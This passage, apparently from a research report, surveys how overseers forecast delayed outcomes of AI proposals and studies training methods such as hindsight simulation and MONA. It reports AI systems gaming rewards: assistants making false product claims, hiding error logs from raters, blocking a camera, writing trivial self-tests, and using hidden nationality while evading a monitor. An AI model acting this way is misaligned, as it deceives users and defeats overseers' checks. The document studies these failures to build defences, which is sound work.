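DellaVigna and Pope's experts were no more accurate if they had higher academic rank, more citations or more experience in the field, although the experts expected highly cited colleagues to do best. Performance on a single trial question predicted accuracy better. Non-experts whose forecast for one simple incentive was 100 points closer to the truth were on average 30 points closer on their other forecasts, while academics were 9 points closer. Using measures like this, DellaVigna and Pope could identify a top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students who beat the academics by 15%.

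Forecasters with good records also did better in other tests. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that small, elite crowds outperformed larger ones in a multi-year forecasting competition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments) predicted the results of a randomised trial better than biosecurity and virology experts did. The trial measured how much language models help people with laboratory work. An overseer whose own interventions take years to show results could still select forecasters by testing them on finished trials whose results they have not seen.

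Training helps with some kinds of question. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a training module of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6–11% in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. However, those questions were about events. In Bernard's study of policy trials, advice on forecasting made no detectable difference.

*Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026) found aids that did improve forecasts of a treatment effect. The study asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an education policy experiment with 3,133 participants. The households were far less accurate than the economists about both average outcomes and treatment effects. Giving households well-calibrated numerical anchors, or paying them for accuracy, improved their predictions about as much as a university-level education or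 structured reasoning did, but they remained far less accurate than the economists.

An anchor helps only if it is close to the truth. Researchers can choose a good one when similar interventions have known results, as in Sierra Leone. But people also respond to numbers unrelated to the effect, such as the range of a slider. An AI system that chooses which past cases to mention in its proposal can influence the overseer's forecast in the same way, so it would be safer for someone other than the AI to choose the anchor.

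### Markets that depend on the decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so the price indicates how likely traders think the event is. Atanasov et al. (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or state probabilities. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But *Crowd Prediction Systems* found no significant difference between a market and polls of forecasters working in teams, so the market's advantage may depend on how well the polls are organised.

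In a decision market, traders bet on the outcome if the overseer approves a proposal and, separately, on the outcome if the overseer rejects it. The operator refunds bets about the option not taken. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for choosing policies by comparing the prices of the two sets of bets.

The difference between the prices may not equal the treatment effect, because the decision can reveal something about the circumstances. Suppose a government's finances are equally likely to be healthy or weak, and it is more likely to approve a jobs programme when they are healthy. Suppose also that the programme reduces the chance of low unemployment by 5 percentage points in both cases.

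| | Healthy finances | Weak finances |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government approves | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of low unemployment with the programme | 75% | 35% |
| Chance of low unemployment without it | 80% | 40% |

Before anyone knows the state of the finances, well-informed traders will put the chance of low unemployment at 68% if the government approves the programme and 44% if it does not. Both prices are correct predictions, but comparing them makes a harmful programme appear to raise the chance by 23 points. Hospital records can mislead in the same way when doctors give higher doses to patients who look ill.

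The problem largely disappears if the overseer knows nothing relevant that traders don't. Otherwise, the overseer can make a few decisions at random, count only the bets on those decisions, and refund the rest. The random decisions don't depend on the circumstances, but they sometimes require carrying out a proposal that looks bad. Traders also have less reason to research a question if they expect a refund nine times out of ten. With a long feedback delay, they would have to leave their money in the market for years.

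### People forecasting with AI assistants

An AI assistant can give an overseer a second forecast within seconds. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 991 people to different assistants and asked them six forecasting questions, such as how many flights would be in operation on a date about five weeks away. People who had an assistant based on the language model GPT-4 Turbo made errors 24–28% smaller than those who had an older chatbot that did not give forecasts.

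The assistant helped even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident and to ignore base rates. When asked directly, this version overestimated the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea nearly sixfold. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who used it and people who used the version built to forecast well, although one question about Bitcoin strongly influenced this result. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Many people's own guesses may have been so far off that almost any specific number helped. An overseer who already has a reasonable estimate might benefit less from a good assistant and be misled more by a bad one.

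*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of experimental effects, whereas the questions in the previous study were about future states. In it, 223 people from a university subject pool predicted 24 effects from an experiment on how people judge men and women who express anger at work. Participants first answered alone and then revised their answers with help from either GPT-4 or a web search. The experiment's results were unpublished, so participants could not look them up with either tool.

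| | Median squared error |
|---|---|
| Participants alone, then with GPT-4 | 0.27, then 0.23 |
| Participants alone, then with web search | 0.30, then 0.28 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.09 |
| Researchers in the field | 0.09 |

Consulting GPT-4 significantly improved the participants' forecasts, but not significantly more than a web search did. Participants who consulted GPT-4 were still much less accurate than GPT-4 alone. They evidently kept much of their first answer, as many people did when given correct advice about the reindeer pasture.

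Averaging helped more with their ranking of the effects. The participants who later used GPT-4 first made forecasts without any advice, and the average of those forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the results, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's average forecast. These correlations mostly reflect differences between the traits that people judged, such as warmth and dominance, and are little evidence about the effects of gender.

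How people use an AI assistant may also affect their forecasting accuracy. In Ming's (2026) pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, some participants had access to AI while they forecast real events. Nine of them used it mainly to check a guess they had already made, and their Brier score was 0.32, worse than if they had always answered 50%. Nine others explored each question jointly with the AI and scored 0.04. This is weak evidence about the two approaches, because Ming sorted people into groups afterwards and the better group was also more curious and intellectually humble. Overall, the 42 people with AI scored about 0.14, compared with 0.15 for people without it and 0.06 for the AI models alone.

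### Combining forecasts when nobody knows how good the AI is

If overseers know how accurate an AI model is and how its errors relate to their own, they can benefit from any new information in its forecast by giving it the right weight. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system was less accurate than the consensus of a prediction market, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

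Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied the harder case in which the overseer does not know how accurate the AI is. An overseer who has to wait years for outcomes is in this position. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the overseer's. With forecasts scaled so that the overseer's own forecast is the best available without AI, using the AI's forecast is guaranteed to reduce the mean squared error only if

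γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the overseer's forecasts that is error).

If half of that variance is error and δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. The more accurate the overseer already is, the less shared error the rule allows.

Byun and Wilder compared the forecasting errors of people with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On questions about events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, and combining the forecasts did not help. On the effects of 43 survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, but the AI was less accurate than people, and combining the forecasts reduced the mean squared error by less than 3%. Asking the AI to argue against the obvious answer made its own forecasts worse, but it also made the correlation negative and raised the improvement from combining to about 6%. An overseer may therefore benefit more from a less accurate adviser whose mistakes differ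 from the overseer's own.

The same reasoning applies to a group of overseers who all consult one AI model. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the crowd's judgement worse. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it. Collecting forecasts before anyone sees the AI's answer avoids the risk and takes little extra effort.

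### AI models forecasting experiments on their own

A language model may appear to predict an experiment's results because they were in its training data. To guard against this when testing AI forecasts of treatment effects in economics, Vivalt used only papers whose results first appeared after each model's reported knowledge cutoff, gave the models no web access, and asked them to report any results they remembered. The models reported no results from the 39 papers that passed the initial screening, but did recognise some from papers Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures. The forecasts still beat a simple benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the most accurately predicted.

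The models' stated uncertainty was also realistic, unlike that of the people in Bernard's study. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained the actual result 75–83% of the time, and the ranges were wider for results that were harder to predict. The newest models only slightly exaggerated differences between effects. When one forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher than another, the result was on average about 0.09 higher. However, Vivalt compared the models with statistical benchmarks, not people, so the study does not show that an overseer should prefer an AI forecast to an expert's.

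Language models have beaten experts in at least one other field. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that the models were also more likely to be right when they were confident. They may do worse at predicting interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions can determine whether an intervention is wise, as the one between cats and the rabbit virus may have done on Macquarie Island.

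Asking the same model for another forecast adds little. Vivalt found an average correlation of 97% between forecasts from identical requests, so they share almost all their errors. Using different models can help. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and forecast the results. Another AI that saw only the original paper and the registered plans forecast about as well as the agents, and the average of six AI judges did better, with a Brier score of 0.179 against the agents' 0.192. An overseer therefore doesn't have to rely on a forecast from the AI that proposed the intervention, which may have a reason to make its proposal look good.

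AI models now forecast events about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an overseer would have to identify the best bots from earlier results.

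The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Wilson's comparison is less open to this objection because it used a current team of professionals. But the questions in these comparisons typically resolve within months and mostly concern events, so matching human forecasters on them does not show that AI can predict what an intervention will change over several years.

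### Whether better forecasts lead to better approvals

None of these studies gave overseers a forecasting aid, let them approve or reject real interventions, and compared the results with those of unaided decisions. Otis used forecasts to choose between two policies with known results, but nobody acted on the choices. One policy in each pair counted as correct even if neither was worth its cost. Byun and Wilder modelled a yes-or-no investment decision and found that AI advice could improve it, but tested this only in simulations. Brekke and Moxnes measured how forecasts affected people's decisions, but in a simulated fishery.

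The best decision also depends on which part of a forecast the overseer uses. When Vivalt selected the most promising tenth of the effects by their optimistic estimates instead of their average ones, 21–40% of the selections changed. An overseer worried about rare but serious harm would use the pessimistic estimates, and might approve yet another set.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a real bakery that used AI to help predict the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw away less food, but it also sold less, perhaps because staff baked closer to the expected demand and ran out more often. If a loaf sells for much more than it costs to make, a bakery can earn more by baking extra, even if some of it is wasted.

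## Training an AI assistant on simulated outcomes

Forecasting aids help an overseer predict an outcome. Another approach is to show the overseer a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement, so that the feedback comes from hindsight rather than foresight. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with shopping assistants in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They trained some on ratings given straight after a conversation, and others on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase.

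### The simulated shop

Each conversation is about one of ten product categories, such as televisions or laptops, and the customer can choose between three products. Each product has a price and eight features, and the shop's list may mark a feature as present, mark it as absent, or leave it out. Only the assistant can see this list, so the customer has to ask about it. The customer has an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and usually wants the cheapest product that meets it.

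Liang and colleagues measure how well the customer does with a score they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any qualifying product divided by the price paid. In one of their examples, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution:

| Television | Price | Resolution | True utility if B lacks 8K |
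|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly told the customer that televisions A and C had 8K resolution. It then recommended B as the cheapest 8K television, a claim its information did not support, and the customer bought B. An assistant trained on simulated outcomes recommended C.

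Right after the conversation, the customer who bought B believes they have found an 8K television for $428 less than C, so a rating given then rewards the false claim. The incentive to make false claims is even stronger when no product qualifies, because an honest assistant then has only bad news to give. In another example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on simulated outcomes told the customer that none did.

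### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two formulas. Let *s* be the true state of affairs, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is the utility the customer can expect in state *s*, given what someone in state of mind *z* will go on to do. The foresight value is

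*F*(*z*) = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) *EU*(*s*, *z*),

where *b*(*s* | *z*) is the probability the customer gives to state *s*, and the sum covers all possible states. The hindsight value is

*H*(*z*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *w*) *EU*(*s*, *z*),

where *P*(*s* | *w*) is the probability that a simulator gives to state *s*, based on its own information *w*.

Foresight value and hindsight value are calculated the same way, except that the first uses the customer's probabilities and the second uses the simulator's. Suppose the customer is going to buy television B, which is worth 1 if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it does not. If the customer thinks both are equally likely, the foresight value is 0. If the assistant's claim raises the customer's confidence in 8K to 95%, the foresight value rises to 0.9, although the television is the same. If the simulator puts the probability of 8K at 10%, the hindsight value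 is −0.8 whatever the assistant claims.

The assistant's words still affect the hindsight value through the customer's decision, and training should reward this influence. Persuading the customer to buy C instead raises the hindsight value to nearly 1. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because a simulator that read the false claim that B had 8K resolution might simulate a satisfied customer, and training would again reward the claim.

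However, the rater remembers the conversation and may give a friendly or confident assistant a better rating even after a bad purchase. The incentive to raise false expectations therefore disappears only to the extent that the rating depends on the outcome.

### Results in simulation and with people

Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people to give ratings during training. The model played the customer, simulated the results and chose which of two shops' assistants was better. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

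During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of its simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. When it was trained on simulated outcomes instead, its true utility ended at 0.18. The same pattern appeared when the assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

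These figures come from training in which the assistant keeps producing new answers and a learned reward model scores them. Immediate ratings did less damage when the assistant learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, where true utility was −0.51. This may be because an assistant that can try new answers finds more ways to exploit the rater's mistakes, just as a wider search for proposals finds more that only look good.

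Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who each used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which Liang and colleagues used to measure regret.

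| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were nearly equal, so an overseer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer either one. These ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, presumably because its customers had more accurate expectations, but not for the assistant trained on immediate ratings.

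The study shows that training an AI assistant on simulated ratings can help real people, at least when they play a customer for five minutes. They were not spending their own money, they chose from a fixed set of questions, and they read answers written in advance. They also learned the outcome within minutes.

Liang and colleagues checked separately whether the simulated rater agreed with people. For each of ten scenarios, they asked 30 people which of two shops they preferred, and the simulated rater's choice matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging, but a rater that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

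### When the simulator is wrong

The outcome in the shop is easy to simulate because it is one step away from the assistant's advice and depends largely on the shop's list of features. A less capable simulator also worked there. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, it was less accurate than the larger model, but true utility still reached 0.12.

Random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. Suppose that 20% of the time, regardless of the product, the simulator is wrong about whether it qualifies. A good purchase at the lowest price then earns 0.6 on average instead of 1, and a bad one earns −0.6 instead of −1. The assistant still earns more on average by recommending products that qualify.

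Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the assistant can learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator treats every television above $1,800 as having 8K resolution, the assistant gets a higher reward for recommending expensive televisions that lack it. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because they don't depend on what it tells the user, but its reward still depends on which product it recommends.

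A simulator based on medical opinion in 1986 would probably have shown patients living longer on encainide, one of the heart drugs that turned out to cause deaths. An assistant trained on those simulated outcomes would have learned to recommend the drug. Its overseers would have become more confident because they had seen the simulated patients survive.

The proof in *RLHS* does not cover this kind of error. It concerns a rater who sees the first *N* steps of an outcome and is more likely to choose the better of two outcomes the more they differ in value. Compared with seeing everything that follows, stopping after *N* steps changes the difference in value by at most

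γ^(*N*+1) (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and *r*max and *r*min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The bound has no term for mistakes in the steps the rater does see, so it assumes that those steps are accurate.

Slow effects require long simulations, even with a perfect simulator. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, showing 50 steps leaves an error of at most 0.09. If γ is 0.99, so that later effects matter more, keeping the error within that limit takes about 760 steps. Longer simulations reduce this error, but an inaccurate simulator may drift further from reality with each additional step.

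Simulators can also misrepresent people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained with a language model told to play a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant 58% of the time when its simulated user had been trained on real users' messages. Enlarging the simulator trained on real messages helped, but using a larger model told to play the user did not.

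One likely reason is that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same customer service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, complained less about errors and gave more favourable ratings. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic users, so an overseer cannot assume that newer models will solve the problem.

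### Raters who see only part of what happened

Simulating the future does not help a rater who cannot see what the assistant did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. A rater who finds no message does not know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the assistant learns during training to hide its errors.

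A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater tends to assume that silence means the assistant skipped the step. The assistant then learns to produce a long log proving its success, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call the earlier problem "deceptive inflation" and this one "overjustification".

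They prove that at least one of these problems must occur when training on such ratings favours the wrong behaviour. They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. The favoured behaviour looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour but is worth less, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

Liang and colleagues report a failure of their own method that fits this analysis. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, option B had them and cost $770, and the list did not say whether option C had them. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes told the customer that only A qualified. The customer bought A, which had a true utility of 0.81 because B was cheaper. The simulated outcome showed only that A met the requirement, so a rater would have had no reason to mark the assistant down.

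In another version of the training, the rater received full information about the outcome, and ratings followed true utility closely. Full information is easy to provide in a shop with three products, but for a real intervention it would include what the rejected alternatives would have done, which nobody can observe.

Researchers have suggested other ways to help raters who see too little. Lang and colleagues show that a training method can sometimes find the best behaviour by accounting for what the rater could see, but the ratings may still contain too little information. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of modelling what raters believe an AI did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead train a second model to find deception in the full record and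 use a verifier to check its reports. They prove that this can deter all deception if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's worst-case expected error is below half the reward for a correct report.

### Longer horizons and real outcomes

Later work has mostly extended the simulation by a few turns of conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply according to how the rest of the conversation might go. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewards a tutor when a simulated student is likely to answer correctly next, and leaves tests with real students and longer-term learning to future work. *StudentSim* (2026) rewards a chess tutor for the quality of the move a simulated student makes after reading its advice. In a human study, that tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, but a better next move does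 not show that the student will play better a month later.

Training on real users' reactions avoids the simulator's errors. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as hindsight. If a user asks for a yes or no and then has to repeat the request, the method computes how the model would have answered with that second message in its context, and trains the model on the difference. This feedback is easy to collect and arrives within seconds, but it reflects only what the user has noticed by then.

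*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer, then rate it again when a seemingly related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. Trust fell for 32 of the 71 answers rated twice and rose for 8. One participant had confidently sent colleagues a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

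This is weak evidence of a general decline, because the study had eight participants and trust, with a p-value of 0.045, was one of five qualities tested. An email also did not prove that the person had acted on the advice. The study does show that later ratings are practical to collect, although two days is far shorter than the delays in most of the cases above.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised study of people who talked with AI. An AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and the users' psychological and social health did not improve. An overseer who approved the AI because of its immediate effect on mood would have been using a poor surrogate endpoint.

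Real outcomes correct a rating only if the user recognises them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But it was above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and most of those users expressed no regret.

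## Training an AI agent on an overseer's predictions

An overseer who sees a good outcome may not notice that the AI reached it by unacceptable means, and training on outcomes would then reward those means. To avoid this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on what an overseer predicts at the time of each action, and keep the eventual results out of the feedback. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to optimize only the immediate feedback on each action, which the overseer gives after considering the action's consequences as far ahead as possible. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents into a training method they could test.

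### What the agent maximises

In ordinary RL, the agent learns to choose the action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ that maximises

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[γ *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ² *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …],

where *r* is the reward for a step, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ sets how much each later step counts. The agent can therefore learn to accept a low reward now in return for a higher one later. But if a later step earns its reward for the wrong reason, training also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible.

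A MONA agent maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards have no effect on what the agent learns to do now. It can still learn a plan that takes many steps, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough, as when a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent earns a high total reward through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack that pays off later, but the agent still gains by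 making its current action look better than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because single-step hacks should be easier to catch. Within one step, the agent has fewer options, and it cannot first tamper with a later evaluation or move into a situation the overseer has never seen. How well this works depends on the size of a step. David Lindner, a co-author interviewed by Filan (2025) in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, suggests judging an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its final result after a day. He would choose the longest step in which the agent cannot do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

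### The blocked camera

One test uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to deliver only one box, so the run ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, deliver the other undetected, and then deliver the first.

Suppose delivering one box takes 6 moves and the trick takes 20. The honest run earns a reward of 0.94 and the trick earns 1.80, so ordinary RL favours the trick. Under MONA, the agent learns from the overseer's prediction after each move. Pushing a box towards the camera delays the delivery that the overseer expects, so it earns less approval than pushing the box towards the hole. The overseer does not need to know that blocking the camera would increase the reward.

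In the experiments, agents trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, and MONA agents learned to deliver one box. MONA worked even when training started from an agent that always blocked the camera. However, the overseer in this test understood the task unusually well, because Farquhar and colleagues computed its approval from the best way to deliver exactly one box.

Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. A wrong move that the agent can undo wastes two moves, which lowers the agent's reward by only 0.02. If the noise is independent for each position and has a standard deviation of 0.01, an agent choosing between the right move and the wrong one chooses wrong 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, which they also tried, it chooses wrong 49% of the time. An overseer can therefore forecast the final result fairly well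 and still give almost no guidance about the next move.

The MONA agent performed less reliably with more noise. Letting it also learn from the rewards of the next several moves helped, but when it learned from too many, the agent used the trick again. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues could find an intermediate number of moves that gave good results without reward hacking. They could find it because they knew the trick, and they acknowledge that real developers would have to guess how many moves a hack needs.

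With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. All the noise was random, so these results provide little evidence about an overseer with systematic errors.

### An agent that writes its own tests

A second experiment trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 649 programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a penalty for length. Separate tests, not used in training, measured whether the program worked.

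After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a working program. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on the separate tests, although both agents received the same ratings.

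The following example, with invented scores, shows why. The rating of the tests counts a tenth as much as the program's score, and the example leaves out the penalty for length.

| | Thorough tests | Ten copies of an easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the tests | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of tests the program passes | 70% | 100% |
| Reward credited to writing the tests, ordinary RL | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Reward credited to writing the tests, MONA | 0.10 | 0.08 |

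If the rater gave both sets of tests 1.0, training would give the MONA agent no incentive to write the thorough ones. When Filan raised this problem, Lindner answered that the rating model probably scored thorough tests higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this is probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial tests, but the team did not try a rater that judged correctness alone. Lindner argues that a person would also find ten identical tests odd, which seems plausible. Still, MONA protects against a hack only if the steps that prepare it look at least slightly worse to the rater than honest ones.

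Sometimes the agent wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. This is single-step hacking, which MONA does not prevent, but the penalty for length outweighed the reward it gained. The experiment was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini, which was already good at such problems, to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In a third task, an agent had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide each case from its summary. With ordinary RL, its decisions depended on nationality even though a monitor found almost no mention of it. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality and were about as good as they could be without that information. Ordinary RL does not always lead to such behaviour. In an auction task that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents sometimes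 tried to coordinate their bids but never did so consistently.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Short-sighted training did not prevent reward hacking when approval was based on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the resulting score as approval. The agent was still trained one step at a time and had no later step of its own to prepare for. But it learned to write summaries that influenced the copy's decisions, and nationality again affected those decisions.

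Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer produces approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. Predict whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| 2. Predict how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects good plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
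| 3. Ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may expect a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| 4. Finish the task personally, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and use the resulting reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5. Let the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards hacks that work in the simulator |
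| 6. Let the agent finish the task in reality, then calculate rewards as in ordinary RL | Gives the same incentives as ordinary RL |

Options further down the table let the agent learn more strategies that the overseer would not have thought of, but more of those strategies may be hacks. Farquhar and colleagues used predictions of an action's usefulness in their main experiments and expect this will often be the right choice. The ranking rests mostly on argument, since their experiments covered only a few of these options.

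The MONA paper proves two results about how well a MONA agent can perform. If the approval equals the value of each action under the best possible plan, the agent learns an optimal plan. If the approval equals the value of each action under an expert's plan, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can replace each of the expert's actions with a better one. Both proofs measure success by the reward as the designers wrote it, so they do not guarantee a good result when that reward is wrong.

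### Replacing perfect approval with a learned overseer

The approval in the camera test came from a known solution, which a real overseer would not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that solution with an overseer that had to learn from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and another the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

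| | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 7.7% | 91.5% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0% | 1,536 |

The agent with the learned overseer usually failed the task. However, the first two rows come from runs that DeepMind had released, with about 650 times as much training, and most of Heath's own settings had only one run each, so the failures do not show that learned approval works badly. The absence of hacking is equally weak evidence that learned approval prevents it because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A fair comparison would use the same amount of training with both overseers.

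MONA is supposed to work when the overseer cannot recognise a hack, but Heath's overseer learned from examples that included hacks, and a longer run would not change that.

### Ngo's objections to short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training gives up a lot for little safety. It requires the overseer to predict which actions will lead to a good result, whereas ordinary RL only requires the overseer to recognise one. Experts are often poor at such predictions, even for well-described policy trials. Short-sighted training also doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead, because the agent may have to plan far ahead to work out what a far-sighted overseer will approve.

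Ngo also thought that prediction would not prevent manipulation. In his example, which Filan retells, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. An overseer judging the first paragraph imagines the finished book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, or makes the book look likely to sell, so the overseer approves the first paragraph. The AI gains from a manipulative plan even though its training covers only one step.

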